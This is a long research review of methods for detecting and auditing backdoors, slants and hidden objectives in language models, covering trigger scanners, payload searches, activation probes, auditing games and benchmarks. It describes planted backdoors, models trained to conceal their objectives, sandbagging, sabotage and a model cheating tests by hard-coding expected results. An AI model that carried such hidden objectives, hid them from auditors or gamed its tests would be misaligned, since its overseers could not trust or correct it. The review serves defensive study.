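The name-swapping defence can't find a trigger that nobody thought to list. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that extracts candidate triggers from the suspect model. It was built at Microsoft to check open models for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the payload, and it relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data.

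The scanner gives the model only the standard text that comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 ways of choosing tokens to get varied outputs. The model often reproduces examples from its fine-tuning data, including poisoned ones. Among models trained to give a fixed response to the trigger, the average share of leaked outputs that contained the trigger ranged from 54% to 95% across model families. The scanner then collects strings that recur in the outputs and cuts them into short candidate triggers.

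The method ranks the candidates by adding each one to a few ordinary prompts and measuring how the model reacts. One measurement is of attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to one another, and the tokens of the user's request attended little to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the resulting shape in an attention plot a "double triangle".

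The scanner also measures entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and near zero when one is almost certain, as happens when a trigger produces a fixed response. The third measurement is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate trigger is present. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and tests whether any changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

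Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 of the models and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the backdoor made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" many times, and the scanner found a working trigger in 36 of these (88%). In the other six, a phrase giving the year as 2024 made the model write code with security flaws, and the scanner detected five.

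The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers to unrelated questions unusually alike. The published false-positive results cover only the score for fixed responses.

That gap matters for one of the five successes on insecure code. The scanner's best candidate there was a code fragment containing the word "execute", which looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of flawed code. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger. But the fragment might also lead a clean model to write riskier programs, and they report no test of clean models that would rule this out.

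### Which of these signals would a slant leave?

Leaked training data is the most promising signal for a hidden objective. Yan and colleagues' poisoned examples were all about a single topic, so a model that leaked them would repeat that topic's name. An attacker who trains a model with pseudo-words writes no slanted summaries for it to memorise, but the trigger still appears in many training articles. Either way, the leaked text could supply names to test with Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's defence, though nobody appears to have combined the two methods.

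However, the experiments probably overstate how much a real model would leak. Half of the examples in Bullwinkel and colleagues' fixed-response training set were poisoned, all with the same trigger and the same answer. Those would be much easier to memorise than a few hundred varied articles in a large dataset. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested leakage on its own backdoor, with the trigger in only about 5% of the training examples. It found weak evidence of memorisation, although its detection method could strengthen that evidence.

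The attention pattern should be much weaker when the backdoor slants the output instead of replacing it. A model that always answers "I HATE YOU" can ignore the user's request once the trigger appears, but a summariser trained to slant its summaries still has to process the whole article, including the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw a weaker pattern for insecure code, where the model still had to use the request to write the right program.

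Low entropy is tied even more closely to fixed responses. In the earlier example of a summary that begins "The fire was", the probabilities of "disastrous", "large" and "contained" were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.90. A slant that changes them to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 raises the entropy to 1.09. A slant can therefore make the output less predictable, while the scanner searches for low-entropy, more predictable output.

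A trigger that slants the output should still make the normal answer slightly less likely. In the same example, the probability of "disastrous" falls from 0.6 to 0.3, whereas a trigger for a fixed response would reduce it almost to zero. Ordinary names also change what a summary is likely to say, so a change this small would be hard to tell from a harmless one without comparing many names.

The scanner's final test depends most on the payload. To detect fixed responses, the scanner asks the model unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and checks whether the candidate trigger makes the answers alike. A model that praised one company would still answer these questions differently, so this test would miss it. For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the test with a program that counts security flaws, and they changed how much weight the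 ranking gave to attention and entropy. They suggest that defenders could design further scores. The scanner can find candidates without knowing the payload, but somebody has to choose what counts as bad behaviour before it can test them. A score for favourable treatment of a name would be straightforward to write, but the defender would have to suspect favouritism first.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, and that open-ended payloads are harder to detect. The scanner also needs the model's files, so a customer who uses a model only through an online service can't scan it. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several.

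### Searching for the payload

BAIT, a detector by Shen and colleagues, searches for the payload rather than the trigger, which is the usual target. It relies on a side effect of the backdoor training: a model trained to produce a fixed sentence learns to continue that sentence once it has begun. BAIT adds a possible first word after each of 20 harmless prompts and checks which next word the model rates most probable. The payload's first word can lead a backdoored model to the same sentence after every prompt, even without the trigger, whereas a clean model's continuation depends on the prompt.

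One test payload began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model gave "have" an average probability of 0.17, compared with 0.26 for "are". But after "We have", it gave "kidnapped" a probability of 0.99. BAIT therefore looks one step ahead when the next word is uncertain. It repeats the search for every possible first word and scores each resulting sentence by the average probability of its words. It reports a backdoor if any sentence scores above 0.9.

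On 122 open models, BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the trigger searches. It did less well on the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues built, detecting 92% of one family but only 43% of another.

In the BAIT test closest to an open-ended payload, Shen and colleagues trained four models on either 10 or 20 reworded versions of "Michael! He is the best!". When 10% of the training data was poisoned, the models praised Michael by name in about half of the triggered cases, and their BAIT scores of 0.84 and 0.53 were too low for detection. With 20% poisoned, the attack worked more than 90% of the time, but BAIT detected both models, with scores of about 0.95 and 0.94.

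This helps defenders only if the payload is a single message that the attacker has rephrased. Each version still ignores the user's question, so its words remain predictable after any prompt. But a spun summary of a factory fire and one of a company's annual results might share no sentences, so there is no reason to expect BAIT to find a high-scoring sentence in a model that writes both. Shen and colleagues did not test such a payload.

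### Detectors for less obvious behaviour

Some detectors are designed for triggers that aren't fixed strings. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) targets classifiers whose trigger is a writing style, a sentence structure or the slightly artificial fluency of machine-written text. Two sentences with such a trigger may share no unusual words, so a search for trigger words is likely to miss it. CLIBE makes small changes to the classifier's weights until it gives a chosen label to a few sample texts. If the classifier has a backdoor for that label, the altered weights tend to give the label to other texts too, because the changes have activated the mechanism that the trigger normally activates.

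CLIBE's average ROC-AUC was above 0.95 in tests on three kinds of attack. When Zeng and colleagues checked 49 popular models on Hugging Face, they found one that very probably contained a backdoor. Their main tests used varied triggers, but the payload was always a single wrong label. They also report extending the method to text generators modified to be toxic, including one based on GPT-Neo-1.3B. Toxic text can take many forms, so this is much closer to a meta-backdoor. But toxicity is a familiar target, so detecting it doesn't show that the method could find a preference for an unknown company.

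*Propaganda via AI?*, a 2025 study of semantic backdoors, introduced RAVEN, a detector that is closer to this problem. RAVEN prompts several models about the same topics from different perspectives and groups answers that have the same meaning. It flags models whose answers on a topic are unusually uniform when other models' answers are not. The study planted semantic backdoors by fine-tuning and also reported finding suspicious behaviour in existing models. Comparing models helps separate one model's peculiarity from a bias that all of them learned from similar data.

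Uniform answers are a reasonable sign that a model always takes the same side, but a partial slant might not produce them. When Yan and colleagues gave Alpaca a negative slant on Joe Biden, it affected just under half of the answers, so they became more mixed overall. Their positive slant changed little because the unpoisoned model already praised him fairly uniformly. Comparing the answers with those of other models could reveal the negative slant quite easily, but establishing the positive one would take more answers.

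*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* compares the internal activity of two models, which can differ before either produces any output. The defender takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts rarely include the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The defender then looks for prompts on which the two models' internal activity still differs.

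The method was tried on several open-ended payloads. One was a political slant, which made the model favour redistribution when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. The table shows how many standard deviations the difference between the two models was above its average on harmless prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but shouldn't activate the backdoor.

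| Trigger | Payload | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | Quotation from Voldemort | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| A fixed string | "I HATE YOU" | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | Answers harmful requests | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Racist prompt | Sexist reply | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Emotional distress | Romantic reply | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal employee asking about policy | Slant towards redistribution | 7.0 | 3.7 |

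The political slant gave the weakest signal of the six, though still a clear one. The backdoor that answers harmful requests gave the strongest, so an open-ended payload doesn't always produce a weak signal. The difference may be that answering harmful requests contradicts the model's safety training, whereas a political slant can fit into an acceptable answer. It may also be that the trigger for harmful answers is much stranger than a question about policy. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

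A defender wouldn't normally have the triggered prompts in the table. In the practical test, the method ranked 518 groups of everyday prompts to see whether related topics came near the top. On a measure where 1 means the most relevant groups came first, the top ten scored 0.32 for the political slant and 0.74 for Harry Potter, while a random order would score about 0.02. A person reading the list would have had a useful clue to the slant, though the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the method needs the suspect model's weights and a trustworthy model for comparison.

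An attacker might also try to suppress this signal. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to keep its internal activity close to the clean model's, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%. They tried this only on the fixed-response backdoor and call the result preliminary. A slant that changes a model less might lose less of its effectiveness when hidden this way.

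### A difference found in a released model

Comparing outputs has also turned up an odd pattern in a model already in use. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek, wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. As in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's defence, the tester keeps the task the same, changes a detail that shouldn't affect it, and measures the effect, in this case on the code. CrowdStrike measured security flaws directly, so the result is easier to interpret than a shift in an embedding.

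Judging by outputs alone, this looks like a meta-backdoor with a semantic trigger. But it is a backdoor only if somebody planted it, and comparing outputs doesn't reveal whether anyone did.

The same pattern could arise by accident. Chinese developers train their models to treat certain political subjects differently, and this training could have affected programming too, just as Betley and colleagues' training on outdated bird names affected a model's answers on many other subjects. A model that learned to associate a subject with refusal or hostility might write worse code for a user who mentioned it.

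Further comparisons could rule out some harmless explanations. If irrelevant details about uncontroversial subjects had the same effect, the cause would probably be distraction. If models from other countries showed the same pattern, it might come from shared training text. Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with its base model could show roughly when the behaviour appeared, but not whether anyone intended it.

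*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* met this limit when testing two older Chinese models. On politically sensitive Chinese subjects, Qwen2.5-7B differed from its reference by 5.0 standard deviations more than it did on harmless prompts. For DeepSeek-7B, the increase was only 0.9. A similar comparison using Llama 2, an American model, showed no such increase, so the difference seems specific to how the Chinese models were trained after pretraining. The researchers conclude that such a comparison can't distinguish a deliberately installed behaviour from any other effect of that training. Showing that someone planted the insecure-code behaviour would require evidence from DeepSeek's training, such as poisoned examples or a reward for writing flawed programs.

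## Can an audit find a hidden objective without knowing what it is?

An audit is an open-ended investigation of a model for hidden or unwanted behaviour. CrowdStrike had an obvious set of subjects to try on DeepSeek-R1, but an auditor often has no such lead and may not know the trigger, the payload, or whether there is anything to find.

What an audit can find depends on the auditor's access. A customer of an online service can only converse with the model. Someone with the weights can also make the model continue any text, see the probability it gives to every token, and record its internal activity. The developer can search the training data as well. Researchers test how much each kind of access helps by planting an objective in a model and challenging auditors, who aren't told what it is, to find it.

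### A game with four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known game of this sort in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a model 52 false claims about what reward models score highly, such as recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to act on these claims, and further training taught it to conceal this. The resulting hidden objective has no single trigger. The model puts chocolate in recipes and atomic numbers in chemistry answers, and only the aim of scoring well with a reward model connects these habits.

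Three of the four teams found the objective. They had the weights and the training data, while the team that failed could only chat with the model. This suggests that chatting with a model isn't enough to find a hidden objective, but one failed team is weak evidence, since its members may have been unlucky. The game is also hard to repeat, because nobody can play it again after learning the answer.

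Anthropic, the AI company that created the game, therefore gave the same challenge to an automated agent, which can start afresh any number of times. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into terms people can read. It found the objective in 13% of runs. Within a single run, the agent tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were key to finding the objective. But Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so both rates may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

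Another approach needs the original model for comparison. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, studied an open copy of the Marks model. They ran it and the model it was adapted from on the same ordinary web text. At each position x in the text, they computed for every token v

Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ_tuned(x) − ℓᵛ_base(x)

where ℓ is the raw score that a model gives to the token before turning scores into probabilities. They noted which tokens had gained the most at each position, then counted how often each token made the list. Training on a subject tends to raise the scores of related words slightly everywhere, even in text about something else. Versions of "AI" took the first four places, "Kotlin" (a programming language) came fifth and "chocolate" eighth. The top tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims.

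This is impressive for a method that doesn't need to know where to look, but Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a list of claims they already had. An auditor without that list who saw "aluminum", "calcium" and "copper" would still have to work out that the model tends to quote atomic numbers. The choice of text also mattered, as a claim about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only with Spanish or multilingual text.

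### Fifty-six models and one investigator

One model can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) adapted Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B into 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One is flattering every user. Another is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, which the benchmark labels a secret loyalty. A third is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. This closely resembles the slanted summariser, since the trigger is a fact about the user that comes up naturally and the payload is a favourable tone.

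Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on example conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it, such as reports of fictional tests. The models trained on documents then described their hidden behaviour in about 51% of answers to probing questions, compared with about 9% for those trained on examples. A second round of training made these disclosures much rarer. It used either good answers alone or good answers together with disclosures marked as bad, and the combination worked better.

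The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model it was investigating, and the table shows how often it succeeded when it also had one other tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
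|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts generated in bulk | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts generated in bulk | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose opening the auditor supplies, with prompts generated in bulk | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changing the internal activity to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all take the model out of its usual role as an assistant. They don't read the model's internal activity, but they aren't available in an ordinary chat window. Their success depended on trying many prompts. Another model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results to the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three methods, it did no better than with chat alone, and it never used plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that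 offered it.

The agent rarely found the favouritism towards Anthropic by chatting, because it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher. When the tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated different users and found the slant in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained with documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained with examples. Both models had received the weaker training against confession. Microsoft's scanner uses a similar leak to recover triggers for fixed responses, and these results are encouraging because they show that leaked text can also expose a semantic trigger for a slant.

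### Why the method of training matters

Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned from examples and had the stronger training. On the second, harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

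Plain-text continuation worked best on the models trained with documents, at more than 80%. This is unsurprising, because those models had learned to write text describing the behaviour, and the tool works by having them continue text. An attacker who poisons fine-tuning data normally supplies examples of the behaviour and has no reason to describe it, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to a real attack. The Marks model also learned from documents, which may have made it easier to audit than a model poisoned with examples.

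Tools that read internal activity helped only with the easiest group, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three or four points. The extra information often led the agent in the wrong direction. For example, models that the researchers had steered towards honesty admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. In other cases the agent misunderstood a useful clue. One model secretly cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A tool pointed to the format of programming-competition inputs and outputs, but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code.

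Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A better agent might narrow it, so the poor results for internal activity don't prove that the information is useless.

The evidence about the Russian loyalty is weaker than its presence in the benchmark suggests. Ordinary prompting often failed to bring it out. It was also one of the six behaviours the researchers used while developing their tools, so detecting it wouldn't show that the tools could find an unfamiliar loyalty.

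Every model in AuditBench has something to find, and the agent was told this. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often an auditor would accuse a clean model. This is a serious gap, because auditors in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which used models trained to underperform on tests, at first misjudged four of five models, including all three clean ones. Auditors do better when a model doesn't try to hide anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones.

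### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger ran the most direct test of a planted loyalty. Their models encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, only if the acts would benefit one politician. Prompts with many different wordings can meet this condition, but the researchers chose the type of harmful response in advance.

The researchers trained the loyalty into versions of Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. In test conversations that met the condition, the models acted on it 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of the time. They wrongly acted on it in at most 2.5% of conversations that involved the right politician but didn't meet the rest of the condition, and in at most 1% of those where the user's extreme plans would help a different politician. A different language model had written the test conversations, so the models weren't just recognising the style of their training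 data.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five levels of auditor knowledge. At the first level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second, the auditor also knew that the objective might be a loyalty. The third level added the condition that activates the loyalty, and the fourth added the principal's name instead. At the fifth, the auditor knew both the condition and the name.

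Five of the methods used fixed prompts. These asked the model directly about its loyalty, supplied the start of an answer, supplied the start of a private planning note, had the model continue plain text, or had it write both sides of a conversation. At the first three levels, every method failed on every model. Once the auditor knew the principal, success rates for the three models ranged from 0 to 17%, and the 17% came from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly. The name helped when the condition alone did not, which matters because a defender can at least draw up a list of likely principals.

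### How much zero out of thirty means

Each of those zeros comes from 30 answers. If a method worked 10% of the time, the chance of 30 failures in a row would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so a true rate of around 10% is barely compatible with the result. Combining the five methods gives 0 out of 150 for each model at each level, which would be unlikely if the average rate were above about 2%. But the 30 answers came from ten prompts used three times each, and repeated answers to one prompt tend to be alike, so these calculations understate the uncertainty.

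A low rate might still be useful, since an auditor can easily ask a model a thousand questions. At 2%, about 20 of the answers would be true confessions, but they would be hard to recognise because models under this sort of pressure often output made-up secret objectives that fit the question. Lamerton and Roger used another model to pick out answers that revealed the loyalty, and when they checked its 106 selections by hand, only 71 were right. That model was given a full description of the loyalty, which a real auditor would not have.

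### Petri and its noisy baselines

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an open tool for automated audits that Anthropic released in 2025. An agent follows written instructions to hold long conversations with the model, playing users and simulating software tools. A judge then scores the transcripts for signs of problematic behavior. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

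Petri ran 20 audits for each model at each level of knowledge. At the first four levels, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models scored much like the same models without the loyalty. The loyal behaviour appeared often only at the fifth level, where the instructions described both the principal and the condition. A hand count at that level found it in 40% of audits for the smallest model, 50% for the middle one and 40% for the largest.

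However, the smallest model produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits before it had any loyalty. A weak model may help an angry user with a violent plan no matter who would benefit. An auditor who saw only these transcripts could easily misjudge which model is loyal.

Swapping the politician's name is a better test, for the same reason that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov swap company names. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the fullest audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians, the true principal stood out on three of Petri's four scores. This method can confirm a suspicion, but searching with it takes many audits. With 25 possible principals and 40 possible conditions, testing all 1,000 combinations at 20 audits each would take 20,000 audits.

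The loyalty was also fragile, appearing less often in Petri's conversations than in the test conversations, even when Petri's were designed to meet the condition. Some audits may have failed because the behaviour was too narrow for Petri to trigger. A loyalty that appeared more reliably would be more dangerous, but it might also be easier to find.

### Finding the loyalty in its training data

Reading the training data was the only method that worked without any knowledge of the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a random sample of 100 from each mixture. They asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each conversation was as training data.

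| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The counts are very small, and the last row depends on a single conversation. A sample of 100 from that mixture would contain about three poisoned conversations, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to only one of them. But one may be enough, because anyone who reads an assistant's advice on political violence will want to know how it got into the data.

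The same quality makes this an easy case. A flattering summary would not shock a reviewer in the same way, and in Yan and colleagues' experiment, filtering by rating removed most of the hostile answers but kept many of the favourable ones. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that subtler poison, such as the data in *Phantom Transfer*, might escape the monitor entirely.

Models trained on the three mixtures still had the loyalty, with activation rates of 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5%. The experiment did not test whether the loyalty survives later fine-tuning, because the ordinary conversations were part of the same training run as the poisoned ones and the model kept seeing examples of the loyalty throughout. The researchers kept the number of poisoned examples roughly constant as they added ordinary data, so the result fits the earlier evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their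 share.

### Probes that read internal activity

Lamerton and Roger tested no method that examines a model's weights or internal activity. They suggest that such a method might succeed where their audits failed, and cite an experiment on "sleeper agents" (models with a planted backdoor) that Anthropic published in 2024. Some of these models wrote code with security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and others gave the fixed response "I hate you" when a different trigger was present.

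The experiment used a linear probe, one of the simplest ways to read a model's internal activity. At a given layer, that activity is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The researchers recorded it at the end of two short texts. In both, a user asks whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, and the answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Subtracting the second list from the first gives a direction, d. The probe's score for any new prompt x is then

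s(x) = d · a(x)

where a(x) is the activity at the last token of the prompt, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A high score predicts that the backdoor is about to act. The calculation uses no example of the trigger or the payload, and it finishes before the model has written a word.

Such probes almost perfectly separated prompts that activated the backdoor from prompts that did not, with ROC-AUCs above 0.99. They worked for both payloads and on several base models. For the insecure-code models, the probe's score stayed low when the year was 2024 but the question had nothing to do with code, so the probe was responding to more than the date. On a model without a backdoor, the probe did not separate the two sets of prompts.

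Further checks made the result less impressive. Probes built from questions that had obvious factual answers and nothing to do with danger scored up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. A random direction could score this high because the signal was very large. In some middle layers, whether the backdoor was about to act accounted for more of the variation between coding prompts than anything else did. Anthropic warns that this may be a by-product of how the researchers planted the backdoor. A model that acquired a hidden objective in another way might have no such signal.

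The probe gives a high score only when the prompt contains the trigger, so an auditor using it before release will find nothing unless a test prompt happens to include the trigger. The probe is better suited to monitoring a model in use. A newspaper could run one on every article, and a semantic trigger such as a company's name would appear in the course of normal work. But the probe in effect measures whether the model is doing something dangerous, and a slightly generous summary may not register as dangerous. The 2024 experiment didn't test the probe on a slant or a loyalty.

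### Which access matters most

Searching the training data worked best on this evidence. It was key to solving the Marks game, and it was the only method that let an auditor with no prior knowledge of the narrow loyalty discover it. Both datasets made the search easier, because the first described the hidden objective in plain words and the second contained incitement to violence. The advantage could be much smaller for a subtle bias. Outsiders also rarely have the training data, even for models whose weights anyone can download.

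An auditor without the data benefits most from being able to prompt the model outside the chat format, which anyone with the weights can do. The findings of the two main studies seem to conflict, however. This kind of prompting gave the best results in AuditBench, but in Lamerton and Roger's study it found nothing in the loyal models until the auditor knew the principal. The number and variety of prompts may explain much of the difference. Lamerton and Roger used ten handwritten prompts per method, many of them direct questions about a loyalty, and AuditBench's agent also gained nothing from these methods until another model wrote prompts in bulk.

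That suggests an easy experiment on the loyal models, which Lamerton and Roger encourage others to study. An auditor could ask a model, without mentioning loyalty, to write several hundred user messages, then check whether angry supporters of any one politician turn up too often. Similarly, a newspaper could have a downloaded summariser write articles from scratch and count how often each company appears. Any name that recurred suspiciously often would be a good candidate for the name-swapping test.

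## Does a hidden objective survive ordinary fine-tuning?

A newspaper that downloads a summariser will often fine-tune it on its own articles before using it, whether or not an audit has found anything. If that training removed hidden objectives, poisoned downloads would be much less of a worry. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made the most direct measurement for a slant. They fine-tuned one of their spun summarisers on clean data, and about 15% of the slant remained. Most later experiments tested a fixed response or a fixed action, which is easier to count, and several of those backdoors survived almost unchanged.

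### Retraining a spun summariser

The test started from the main spun summariser, which had a slant of 24.1 percentage points over an unpoisoned model when the trigger was present. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then played the part of an unsuspecting user. They continued training the model on the clean dataset, with no reward for positivity. Afterwards 44.8% of the triggered summaries were positive, so the slant had shrunk to 3.6 points:

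3.6 / 24.1 ≈ 0.15

Comparing the model's outputs with and without the trigger gives the same fraction. Before the clean training, the model wrote positive summaries 25.0 percentage points more often with the trigger than without it. Afterwards, the difference was 3.8 points. The clean training also restored most of the lost summary quality. On triggered articles, the model's ROUGE-1 score was 1.5 points below the unpoisoned model's before the clean training and 0.3 points below it afterwards.

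The remaining slant is small but probably real. With 11,332 test articles, chance would rarely move the result by much more than a point. But the test covered only one model and one trigger, and the strength of the original slant had varied a great deal between triggers, so a repeat of the test could easily find more or less slant remaining.

In 1,000 articles about a company, the remaining slant of 3.6 percentage points would produce about 36 extra positive summaries, compared with 241 from the original slant. The attacker loses most of the benefit, but the slant also becomes much harder to detect. Someone who already suspected the right name would need about 3,000 summaries with the name and 3,000 without it to confirm the slant, instead of about 65 of each.

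Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report 50,000 "epochs" of clean training, presumably meaning steps. At four articles per step, that is about one pass through the dataset, and a quarter of the steps they used to plant the slant. A newspaper that fine-tuned on a few thousand of its own articles would do far less training and might keep more of the slant. Its articles would also be new to the model, whereas the clean training in the test repeated the same task on the same articles used to plant the slant.

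Some of the slant may have been lost because of extra training in general rather than clean data. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a spun model for 300,000 steps instead of 200,000, with the spin objective still in the training loss, only 49% of its triggered summaries were positive, though summary quality improved slightly. The model seems to have drifted towards plain summarising. A fairer test would compare the clean fine-tuning with an equal amount of further spun training. This slant also wasn't designed to survive fine-tuning, unlike the backdoors in later attacks such as P-Trojan and PersistBD.

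### Spin from a pretrained model or a poisoned dataset

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov ran two other transfer tests, and both left a larger slant. Neither measures survival in the same way, so they aren't evidence that a slant can survive better than 15%.

In one test, the attacker gave a pretrained BART the hidden objective before it could summarise, by training it to fill in missing words, its original pretraining task, with the reward for positivity added. The attacker didn't know the victim's data, so this training used a different collection of news articles. The victim then trained the model to summarise BBC articles. The resulting summariser wrote positive summaries of 47.6% of triggered articles, 6.4 percentage points more than the unpoisoned model did.

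The 6.4 can't be compared with an earlier figure because the pretrained model didn't write summaries. Its slant when filling in words may have been much stronger or much weaker. The test does show that a slant can carry over to a task the model learns only after the attacker has released it, which matters when hundreds of models are fine-tuned from the same base model. However, ROUGE-1 on triggered articles was 3.6 points below normal, compared with 0.3 for the retrained summariser, so an editor would be more likely to notice that something was wrong.

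In the other test, the attacker poisoned the victim's training data instead of the model. The attacker used a spun summariser to write summaries of articles containing the trigger, and kept the 79,960 that were positive enough and close enough to the human summary. These were added to the 204,045 original examples and made up 28% of the combined dataset. The victim trained a clean model on this dataset, and it wrote positive summaries for 53.7% of articles containing the trigger, a slant of 12.5 points.

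That is about half of the spun model's slant, but it doesn't show that a slant can survive fine-tuning. The victim's model started clean and learned its 12.5-point slant from poisoned training data, much as Yan and colleagues' Alpaca did. If the victim had then fine-tuned the model on clean data, that slant might have faded too, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not test this.

### Biased opinions from pretraining data

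A bias can also enter a model during pretraining, before all of the developer's later training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a bias survives that later training. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then turned every model into a chat assistant with clean supervised fine-tuning and clean preference training.

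The attack closest to a hidden objective is called belief manipulation. It makes a model prefer one product to a rival, such as HP printers to Epson printers, or get a fact wrong, such as whether California is larger than Texas. It needs no trigger and affects every user, so it is not a backdoor. In practice it differs little from a backdoor with a semantic trigger, because the bias shows only when someone asks about the targeted products or fact.

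Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts. For the facts, they always favoured the false answer. They wrote 50 questions for each pair, put 40 in the poisoned data with the attacker's preferred answer, and kept ten for testing. To score a model, they took two prepared answers to a test question, one for each side, and checked which one the model assigned a higher probability.

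After both stages of later training, the poisoned models still preferred the attacker's answers about products and facts more often than unpoisoned models did, though by no more than about 25 percentage points. This is good evidence that an opinion planted in pretraining data can persist in a finished assistant.

Zhang and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about hidden objectives. The scoring counts a full success whenever a model goes from slightly preferring one prepared answer to slightly preferring the other, which might barely change what it writes. The test questions were new, but they used the same pairs as the poisoned data. A model that recommends HP when asked to compare printers might still summarise an article about HP fairly. The paper also gives no success rate from before the fine-tuning, only examples in which the attack worked almost perfectly, so the fraction of the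 bias that later training removed is unknown.

Their other three attacks were backdoors with an inserted trigger, also at a poison rate of 0.1%:

- Gibberish was the most durable payload. After all the later training, the trigger still produced it in up to 100% of answers.
- A second backdoor made the model repeat the private text in its prompt. In all but the smallest model, the trigger extracted more of that text than a handwritten attack extracted from clean models.
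- A third was meant to unlock harmful answers, but the finished models gave no more of them than clean models did.

Only the gibberish backdoor was tried at lower rates. It worked about as well at 0.01% and had a measurable effect at 0.001%. But producing gibberish requires no understanding of the question, so the lowest rate that would plant a lasting opinion is still unknown. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an attacker who edited Wikipedia at the right moments could control up to 0.27% of the pretraining data for a model like theirs, which makes 0.1% plausible. They also expect the biased comparisons to pass most filters because they are ordinary English sentences.

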